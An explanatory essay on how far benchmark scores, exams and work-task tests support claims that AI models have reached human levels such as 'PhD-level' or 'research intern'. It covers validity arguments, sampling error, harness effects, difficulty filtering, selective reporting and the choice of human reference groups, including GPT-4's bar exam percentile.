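# Benchmarks and real work as evidence that an AI model has reached a human level

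## What a claim of human-level performance says

AI companies, and the people who write about them, often describe a model's ability by comparing it to a kind of person, such as a high-school student, someone with a doctorate or a practising lawyer. Such a comparison is a level claim. People usually support it with a score on an exam written for humans or on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used by researchers to compare AI models. Some developers also test models on tasks taken from paid jobs. How well any of these results supports a level claim depends on what the claim covers, which the people making it seldom specify.

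When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking with "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", as Tangermann reported in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, responded at a conference the next month. He called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said that current systems had some capabilities at that level but were not generally capable, and that with the right phrasing a user could still lead them into mistakes in high-school mathematics and simple counting.

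The two men disagreed less than the word "nonsense" suggests. A model that answers hard chemistry questions and then miscounts a short list fits both accounts. They differed over the target tasks, meaning all the tasks that a claim about a model's level covers. Hassabis wanted PhD-level performance "across the board", including on easy tasks, while OpenAI's evidence came from selected hard ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) listed 94.6% on the 2025 AIME (a mathematics contest for high-school students), 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 84.2% on MMMU (questions that combine text and images), 46.2% on the hard part of HealthBench (health conversations) and, for the stronger GPT-5 pro, 88.4% on GPQA (very difficult science questions). The passage gives no human score for any of the five.

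Altman had already compared earlier models to students. In a briefing that the BBC covered in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he said that GPT-3, from 2020, had felt to him like a high-school student and GPT-4, from 2023, like a college student. A month before the briefing, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything". Later claims used job titles. In October 2025 Altman thought it plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, a forecast that TechRadar quotes in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. By September 2026 the claims were about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose name for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI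 had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Much the same objection applies to Altman's comparisons with students, which described what a conversation with each model felt like.

### Terms for reading a score

An item is one question or task in a test. The human baseline is the measured performance of people who work through the same items as the model, and the reference group is the people whose scores define the level in question. If doctoral chemists answer 70% of a set of chemistry items correctly and a model answers 80%, the model has outscored a reference group of doctoral chemists. If the testers had instead recruited undergraduates, or chemists working outside their specialism, the same 80% would have been compared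 with a different baseline and supported a different claim.

Test designers interpret scores in two ways. A norm-referenced interpretation compares a candidate with other people, for example by reporting that she did better than 90% of those who took the test. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares her with a standard that the examiners fixed beforehand, as in a driving test, where other candidates' performance doesn't affect the result. "PhD-level" can be read either way, and the two meanings are very different. In the norm-referenced sense, a model is PhD-level if it scores as well as people with doctorates on some set of questions. In the criterion-referenced sense, it has to do what a university requires for the degree, which is normally to produce original research that examiners accept. A multiple-choice test can't show that a model meets that requirement, however many questions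 it has.

The remaining term, validity, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes this definition, which the main American associations for education research, psychology and measurement have agreed on. Validity in this sense applies to a conclusion drawn from a score. The same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so nobody can say whether a benchmark is "valid" without knowing what someone wants to conclude from it.

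AI researchers often skip this step. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), when a model does well on a benchmark of mathematics problems, researchers commonly report that it has mathematical reasoning ability, as though the score and the ability were the same thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread gaps in the case that their scores measure what the designers intended.

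### From answers to a decision

Educational testing has a method for this problem. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Michael Kane (2013) proposed that anyone who draws a conclusion from a test should write it out as an argument, stating every inference between the answers and the conclusion and the assumptions behind each. For Kane, validating the conclusion then means checking whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible. The inferences usually run from answers to a score, from the score to performance on all similar items, from there to performance on tasks outside the test, and finally to a decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the method to machine learning and compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can bring down the conclusion even if the others are sound.

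**Answers to score.** The tester assumes that the scoring rule rewards good answers and only those. This assumption can fail, as it does on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A model may offer five labels for a picture and gets full credit if the official one is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore earn a perfect mark on a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Another model might label a photograph of a dog in a street with two other breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, and get no credit, though every guess is plausible. They cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label. Adding items to a benchmark does not correct a fault in its scoring rule.

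**Score to similar items.** A score describes the items in the test, while a level claim concerns items nobody has asked yet. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score on n items is the average

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the tester uses it to estimate the average over every item that the same process could have produced. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make this estimate sound: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population of items, and there are enough of them. The last is plain arithmetic. If a model's score is p, its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so 90% on 100 items carries a standard error of 3 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 84% to 96%. If people score 87% on the same items, such a test can't say whether the model is above or below them. With 1,000 items the range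 shrinks to about 88% to 92%.

A test is no longer independent of the model when a developer trains the model on the test items or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. People who write exams assume that candidates have not seen the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likens a contaminated model to a student who received some or all of the questions before the exam.

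Even without contamination, a score can depend on the particular items in the test. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. The models they retested did about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how good any of them is. Moritz Hardt generalises the point in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), where he argues that rankings of models are the main scientific product of benchmarks. But a level claim needs either a fixed standard, where the absolute score matters, or a ranking that includes people. The evidence for stable rankings comes from comparing models with each other, so it doesn't show that people would keep their place in the order.

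**The inference from similar items to tasks outside the test** is the most important one in a claim of human-level performance, and it usually has the least evidence behind it. The primer *Validation of educational assessments* states the underlying assumption that performance in the test setting reflects meaningful performance in real life. For people, there is often some reason to believe this. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, use the bar exam as an example. A student who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. They argue that a model's pass shows only that it produces correct-looking answers to legal questions.

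Their conclusion that, for AI, such a test measures only performance on the test itself seems too strong. Someone could investigate whether a model's exam score predicts the quality of its legal work by measuring both. But the argument does establish that the link between exam and job performance observed in people can't be assumed to hold for models and has to be shown separately for them.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why adding more items of the same type won't show which ability a test measures. Suppose that a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant documents. Both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions about supplied texts" fit that result. The two descriptions predict the same results for every item in the test, but differ once a request requires finding the current law. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which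 introduces a benchmark of 2,500 specialist questions, acknowledges a similar limit in a passage quoted by Riemer and Peter: a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

**Tasks to decision.** A firm that accepts a level claim still has to decide whether to use the model, for what, and with how much checking. That depends on costs, what happens after an error, and who bears the consequences, none of which a test score contains. Measurement scholars dispute whether this decision belongs in the chain. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified are incompatible concerns, which the single word "validity" has muddled. His separation is useful for level claims because a model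 may match junior lawyers on some set of tasks and a law firm may still be right to keep it away from clients.

The four inferences can also fail jointly when each has good evidence of its own. In a hypothetical case from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions about supplied text correctly, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both figures can be correct without the reviewed memos being nearly always right. Suppose that on 20% of requests the tool misses a controlling precedent without inventing anything. The benchmark never required a search, and the reviewers were looking for false citations, so nobody notices, and one memo in five goes out with a serious defect. Reynolds also describes a real episode in which sellers of legal-research tools advertised them as free of "hallucinations" (confident statements of false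 information) because the tools drew on trusted databases. When outside researchers measured two of the leading products, each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

### The five parts of a testable claim

To stop studies from meeting only at a shared phrase such as "legal reasoning", Reynolds asks evaluators to record five things about each result: the object they tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A level claim needs nearly the same list with people added to it. Whoever makes one should state the system and its harness, the reference group, the target tasks, the conditions, and the required quality and success rate. (The period comes in with the system, since a product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes.)

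The harness, which is the software around a model in a test (its tools, memory, instructions and number of attempts), can determine the result. Human testers solve essentially all of the unfamiliar game-like puzzles in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the standard harness, which discards that reasoning after every move. Calling the model "human-level on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore about right when it keeps its reasoning, but wrong under the standard harness.

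Altman's phrase refers to people with PhDs, but the words "in anything" make it impossible to recruit a human baseline for the claim. A person with a doctorate in medieval history is not an expert in organic chemistry, and nobody alive has PhD-level expertise in every field.

Quality and success rate are the parts people most often leave out, although OpenAI came close to giving them at the same launch. OpenAI reported that on an internal benchmark of tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". This is much better than the sentence about PhDs because it identifies a kind of work, a comparison group and a rate. If judges compared two equally good experts and never declared a tie, each expert would be rated comparable or better half the time. If the judges allowed ties, each would be rated that way more than half the time.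 "Roughly half" is therefore parity at best. The figure also doesn't show how bad the work was in the other half, which may be the first thing a buyer wants to know about a contract or a shipping plan.

The table below breaks Altman's claim into the five parts and compares it with a narrower, testable claim whose details are invented for illustration. The last column gives OpenAI's later definition of a "research intern".

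| Part | "PhD-level expert in anything" | A version that someone could test | OpenAI's "research intern" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and harness | GPT-5, harness unstated | One dated version of GPT-5 pro, with no search or other tools | "A system", with no version or harness in the definition |
| Reference group | People with PhDs, field unstated | People with a doctorate in organic chemistry | A skilled researcher, whose working time gives the length of a task |
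| Target tasks | Anything | New closed-ended questions in organic chemistry, written to a published specification | Well-defined research tasks, including some of a few days |
| Conditions | Unstated | Same wording and time limit for both, one attempt, no outside help | Human direction, amount unstated |
| Quality and success rate | Unstated | At least as many right answers as the median chemist, on enough items to rule out chance | Unstated |

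The testable version is modest because it covers only what a question-and-answer benchmark can show. A criterion-referenced claim might instead be that the system produces a thesis that examiners accept in at least eight cases out of ten, given a research question that a chemistry department has approved for a doctoral project, a named set of tools and no help after the first instruction. Both are fair readings of "PhD-level in chemistry", but a model could meet the first standard while being nowhere near the second.

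### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met Altman's first deadline, and this time it defined "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", up to jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

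This is clearly better than the school grades because OpenAI specifies the kind of task, gives its length in human working time and admits that a person is directing the work. By contrast, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown is well placed to judge, but outsiders cannot check his preference.

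The definition is still not specific enough to test. It uses a skilled researcher's time as its yardstick, so the word "intern" doesn't affect what a test would have to measure. OpenAI also sets no success rate, so a system that finishes one suitable task in ten would meet the definition as well as one that finishes nine. The company reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but these are its own measurements, which relied on an automated classifier to judge outcomes and excluded sessions with uncertain results.

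The phrase "under human direction" is also broad, because OpenAI never limited the amount of direction. Over the last six months of its data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the few days in the definition. This doesn't contradict the claim, but the wording covers both an assistant who needs one briefing and an assistant whose supervisor has to correct the work several times in a day. A research group would value the two very differently.

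OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. To make its claim testable, OpenAI would have to publish the share of few-day tasks that the system completes with no more than a stated number of interventions, and give the same tasks to human interns.

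## Choosing the tasks, and why one model gets different human levels

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has enough published scores to show how much an apparent human level depends on the task. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November.) The tables in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contain 40 rows of results, most of them beside scores for other models. None of the tables has a column for people, so human figures have to come from other sources.

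Two of the nine tests below have a human comparison. An unsigned leaderboard page, insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), puts experts with doctorates at 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, compared the model with people directly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

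| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People | Implied level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96.0% | 69.7%, experts with doctorates | Above those experts on these questions |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness | Testers solve essentially all | Level with people or below them, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | No human figure with the score | None |
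| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | No human figure with the score | None |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 63.4% | No human figure with the score | None |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6%, with partial credit | No human figure with the score | None |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | No human figure with the score | None |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | No human figure with the score | None |
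| GeneBench Pro (science) | 37.1% | No human figure with the score | None |

The last column can't be filled in from the scores alone, so there is no support for reading 97.6% as genius or 37.1% as a beginner's result. A score of 37.1% on GeneBench Pro would be excellent if specialists average 25%, but poor if they average 90%.

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows a clearer split. In the same tables, it scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores would place it above people with doctorates on the science questions but far below the ordinary testers on the games. Part of the gap may come from the test software, but a difference this large makes it hard to assign the model a single human level.

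### Why one test tells us more about a person

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose a general factor of intelligence, called *g*, in 1904. The correlations are far from perfect, but they let an employer learn something about an applicant's ability to plan from an exam that didn't test it.

A model's profile relative to people is much more uneven, so its level depends on how the tester mixes the tasks. An invented example shows how much. Suppose that knowledge and planning each follow a bell curve among people and correlate at 0.5. A model stands 2 standard deviations above the average person in knowledge and 1 below in planning. A test gives knowledge the weight w and planning the rest, 1 − w. The model's combined result is then

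2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

To turn this into a percentile, the tester needs the spread of the same combined result among people, which is

√(w² + (1 − w)² + 2 × 0.5 × w(1 − w))

The spread is below 1 for any mixture, because people's strengths in one ability partly offset their weaknesses in the other. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the model's position in standard deviations.

| Weight on knowledge | Model's combined result | Spread among people | Position | Percentile |
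|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.00 | +2.00 | 98th |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.87 | +0.58 | 72nd |
| 20% | −0.4 | 0.92 | −0.44 | 33rd |
| 0% | −1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 16th |

The model is the same in every row. At a weight of one third it is exactly average, but a company advertising it could report the 98th percentile and a critic could report the 16th, and both would be telling the truth.

The same numbers show why the exam works better for human applicants. If a person is 2 standard deviations above average in knowledge and the correlation is 0.5, the best guess is that she is 1 standard deviation above average in planning. About 88% of people with her knowledge plan at least as well as the average person, and only about 1 in 100 plan as badly as the model does. An examiner used to testing people will therefore wrongly expect the model to plan well, even though the exam measures knowledge accurately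 for both people and the model.

### The objection from correlated scores

A reasonable objection is that scores correlate strongly across models too, so perhaps models also have something like *g*, and a good result on one test does predict good results elsewhere.

Models that score well on one task do tend to score well on others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about sport. The average rank correlation across all pairs of tasks was 0.64. Correlations for individual pairs were as high as 0.93, between two tasks that require recalling attributes from a list, and as low as 0.11, between a task on sport and one on working out who is lying. Kearns also describes two earlier studies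 that found average correlations of 0.56 (29 models) and 0.73 (591 models). In the larger study, a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and the researchers named it "artificial general ability" after *g*.

Some of this agreement comes from model size, since bigger models do better at most things. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation dropped to 0.48, which is still substantial. He argues that the single dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size, and his statistical model replaces it with two large factors and a smaller one. But a version of his statistical model that left size out and only rescaled the scores, to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%, split the factor in almost the same way. So the rescaling seems to have contributed more to the split than the control for size did. The number of general abilities that researchers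 find in AI models therefore depends a good deal on how they treat the scores.

Even if one factor explains nearly all the differences between models' scores, a model could still be at different levels relative to people on different tasks. Imagine three models that score 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 standard deviations above the human average in knowledge, and 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 below it in planning. The two sets of scores rise together and correlate perfectly, yet each model is 3 standard deviations higher relative to people in knowledge than in planning. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it only describes how models differ from each other, and it would stay the same if every model moved equally far up or down relative to people on one task.

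BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks, chosen from a collection of 204, on which no model had beaten the average human rater. Kearns's correlation of 0.64 would be no different if the benchmark consisted of tasks on which every model beat the raters. The correlation supports a forecast that a model that outranks its rivals on one task will outrank them on another, but someone has to test people on each task to compare the model with them.

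Gaps in a model's profile can close quickly, as Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 shows, and a future model might outperform people on every task that anyone thinks to test. "Above human level" would then be true across those tasks, but each would need its own evidence, because strong results on some tasks would not establish the model's level on others.

### Tests that designers filter by difficulty

Test designers usually select their tasks, often by keeping the hard ones or the easy ones. When they keep the hard ones, it matters a great deal who finds them hard.

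Humanity's Last Exam tested submitted questions on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. This kind of filter can make a model look worse than an equally able human. Suppose that a model and a human expert each answer 700 out of 1,000 expert questions correctly, and that which questions she gets right is unrelated to which ones the model does. Removing the questions that the model got right leaves 300, on which the model scores 0% and the expert still scores about 70%.

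The exam has still served its purpose, which was to leave room for models to improve. They have since improved, and TecAdmin gives 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, a figure from Anthropic's own table. But early scores were low partly because of the filter, so they were weak evidence that models were far below experts. The filter also lowers scores most for the models the organisers used and for similar ones, so some of the later rise may come simply from newer models failing on different questions.

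BIG-Bench Hard has a filter of the same kind. It kept only tasks on which models trailed the average rater, so models were below people on every task at the start by construction. GPQA Diamond filters on people's answers instead. According to insidejob, it consists of 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the 69.7% for experts must come from other experts. These questions are good at separating chemists from non-chemists, but they may bear little resemblance to a chemist's ordinary work.

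Other tests use tasks that people find easy. One from early 2026 asks a single question: a user wants to get a car washed at a place 50 metres away, and should they walk or drive? The sensible answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to the models through his company's software and made them choose between walking and driving. His summary on a discussion site, felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, reports that 11 of the 53 got it right on a single run. When he asked each model ten times, only five were consistently right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right.

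Later results are better, though it is hard to say by how much. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models by the same company, 12 chose driving and 22 chose walking. In a second Opper poll of 30 models, driving got 15 of 29 votes. The groups of models differ and include some old ones, so 21%, 35% and 52% don't form a trend. GPT-5.4 Mini still recommended walking. A third Opper poll asked instead whether to walk or "take my car", and all six models answered correctly, including GPT-5.4. The new wording may have helped by drawing attention to the car, but six models are too few to tell. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

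IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took models' failures on the question as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. Those failures do disprove the claim that the models are reliable on everything people find easy. But people shared this question because models got it wrong, and didn't share the thousands of equally simple questions that models answered correctly, so it provides almost no evidence of how common such failures are. To estimate the failure rate, a tester would have to write many questions with the same structure (an errand that requires bringing an object along) before seeing any answers. The tester would also have to give them to people, because Wunderlich's statement that any human "instinctively knows" the answer is an empirical claim too.

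### The scores that developers choose to publish

After designers choose a benchmark's tasks, model developers choose which benchmarks to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

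Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their data fit that conclusion but don't quite establish it. They recorded what developers highlighted and left out the longer technical documents, so they cannot say which results a company obtained and withheld. The developers also released different kinds of models, including some for images and sound, which would need different tests anyway.

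Their evidence on labels is harder to explain away. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others put it under "reasoning", and xAI once put it under "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who sees a high score under "reasoning" will naturally think the model has reached a human level in reasoning generally, when what it did was write short programs.

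Broad labels also don't show how much each subject counts toward the score. The researchers classified the subjects in five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Science made up 30.4% of the material, mathematics about a third of that, and art and design 3.1%. In Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are mathematics. A "general" level from such tests applies to their particular mix of subjects, just as the 72nd percentile in the invented example applied to an equal mix of knowledge and planning.

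Astra's launch announcement shows a milder form of selection within one document. OpenAI opens with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. It puts the 41.4% on AutomationBench and the 37.1% on GeneBench Pro in tables further down. OpenAI did publish these weaker results, along with a score for Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam that is almost 8 points higher than Astra's. But news reports tend to repeat the opening. The tables also show the best result at any effort setting, and customers may use a different one.

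A developer can also choose among versions of its model. Reiter (2025) summarises research by Singh and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human judgements of models' answers. Large companies submitted many variants and published only the best one's result. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 4.6 points above the true value through luck alone. If the human baseline is measured only once, the comparison favours the model regardless of which tasks were chosen.

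### Bundling steps into jobs

A tester must also decide where one task ends and the next begins. A model that gets each step of a job right 95% of the time sounds dependable. If the job has twenty steps, all of them have to succeed, and failures are independent, the chance of finishing it correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. To finish 95% of such jobs, the model would need about 99.7% on each step.

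Independence is a strong assumption. If the model's errors all fell in the same few jobs, it could finish up to 95% of them. If it caught and repaired half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise to 97.5% per step and about 60% for whole jobs. So a model's success rate on jobs can't be calculated from its success rate on steps, and has to be measured by running the jobs.

Bundling steps into whole jobs can also change whether a model or a person scores higher on the same work. An employee might get only 93% of the steps right at first but catch four out of five of her errors. After corrections, she gets 98.6% of the steps right and completes about 75% of the jobs. A benchmark of single steps, scored on the first answer, puts the model ahead by 95% to 93%. A test of whole jobs puts her ahead by 75% to 36%, if the model corrects none of its errors.

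Partial credit has an effect similar to scoring single steps. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 allows partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model completes 72.6% of the tasks. Partial credit may well be the right measure for a draft that a person will finish, but a half-completed bank transfer is usually worth nothing.

### How benchmark papers choose their tasks

*Measuring what Matters*, a November 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, shows how carefully researchers make these choices in published work. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 specialists read those and kept 445. For each paper, the review recorded what the researchers wanted to measure, how they picked the tasks, how they scored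 the answers and what they claimed.

Most benchmark authors combined several ways of picking items. In 55.2% of the papers, they at least partly used targeted sampling, deliberately choosing items from a space of tasks they had mapped out. In 46.2%, they filtered a larger collection by stated rules. They used random sampling from a defined space, which best supports a statement about the whole space, in 17.1% of the papers and used it alone in 7.0%.

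Many authors relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data are readily available. One passage of the review implies that 39.3% did so, and another implies 27.0%. The reviewers use the AIME contest to illustrate the problem. Its authors write for students without calculators, so they choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

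Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so the difference between doing a step and doing a whole job matters for most of them. Only 32.4% of the papers compared the models with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% have to guess whether a small lead is more than chance.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so many of the classifications were judgement calls. Different reviewers might have found 12% or 20% for statistical tests, but they are very unlikely to have found a majority.

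### Listing, sampling and reporting by type

A tester who wants to support a claim that a model has reached a human level should first list the tasks the claim covers, then design the test from that list. For a job, the list could come from a month of work records. For "PhD-level in chemistry", a department could list what its doctoral students do, including reading, failed experiments and writing.

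People will disagree about which tasks to include, and the right choice depends on the claim. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that deliberately leaves out government and real estate. It covers eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance. They think it is a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy. Their selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but it would be wrong for a claim about office work in general, because a model could lead on GDPx without having been tested on most of that work.

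Next, before running any model, the tester divides the list into types and draws items at random from each. Jobs that people do as a whole should not be split into smaller tasks. Each type also needs enough items. For example, GDPx has 206 tasks, fewer than 19 per field on average. If the tasks are marked pass or fail, a 50% success rate on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a beginner from an expert in many fields.

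Finally, the tester reports the model's and the people's results side by side for each type of task. The example below uses invented numbers for a claim that a model handles customer requests at an online shop as well as an employee with a year's experience. There are 200 requests of each type.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Share of staff hours | Model | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
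| Questions about products and deliveries | 60% | 20% | 97% | 92% |
| Refunds that require a change to an account | 30% | 35% | 80% | 88% |
| Disputes that last several days | 10% | 45% | 30% | 75% |
| Overall, weighted by requests | | | 85% | 89% |
| Overall, weighted by hours | | | 61% | 83% |

The model is only 4 points behind when the tasks are weighted by number of requests, which might be reported as near-human, but 22 points behind when they are weighted by hours. The shop's manager would probably learn more from the first three rows than from either total. They show that the model can answer the questions, a person should check its refunds, and the disputes should stay with the staff.

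## Choosing the people a model is compared with

An online shop would reach a different verdict on a model if it compared the model with employees in their first week, employees with one year's experience, or its most senior staff. The model's score would stay the same, but its percentile, the share of the reference group that scores below it, would change.

If scores in the group follow a bell curve, the percentile depends on a single number:

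z = (model's score − group's average) / group's spread

The table compares three invented groups, all with the same standard deviation, to a model that scores one standard deviation above the average adult.

| Reference group | Group's average, in adult standard deviations | z | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 0 | +1.0 | 84th |
| University graduates | +1.0 | 0 | 50th |
| Specialists | +1.5 | −0.5 | 31st |

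Equal spread is a generous assumption for the last row, because specialists have all passed through similar training and selection, so their scores may lie closer together. If their spread were half that of adults in general, z would be −1 and the model would fall to the 16th percentile.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute about a reference group concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. It carries 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. OpenAI reported a score of 298, while ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports 297, from tests by the law professors Daniel Katz and Michael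 Bommarito.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to trace the source of the percentile. He explains that the exam's organisers publish no percentiles and that OpenAI cited no source for its figure. A draft paper by the testers mentioned only a chart "from a recent exam administration". The most prominent public charts came from Illinois, and the February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Martínez doesn't prove that anyone used this chart, but it fits the claim, unlike the July chart.

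The February bar exam is unusual because many of the candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeat takers and 284 were first-timers. The median score on the charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
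| February sitting | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July sitting | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. The other two are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-time takers' scores. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8, according to official data. The organisers scale the written half to match, so Martínez doubled that figure to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He estimated the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate, assuming a bell curve.

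It is easy to check how he got from first-timers to those who passed. Out of 100 first-time takers, about 62 score below GPT-4, and about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those 31 leaves 69 who passed, of whom 62 − 31 = 31 scored below GPT-4. That is 45%. (The paper's abstract has 48th, but its results have 45th, and the arithmetic supports the lower figure.)

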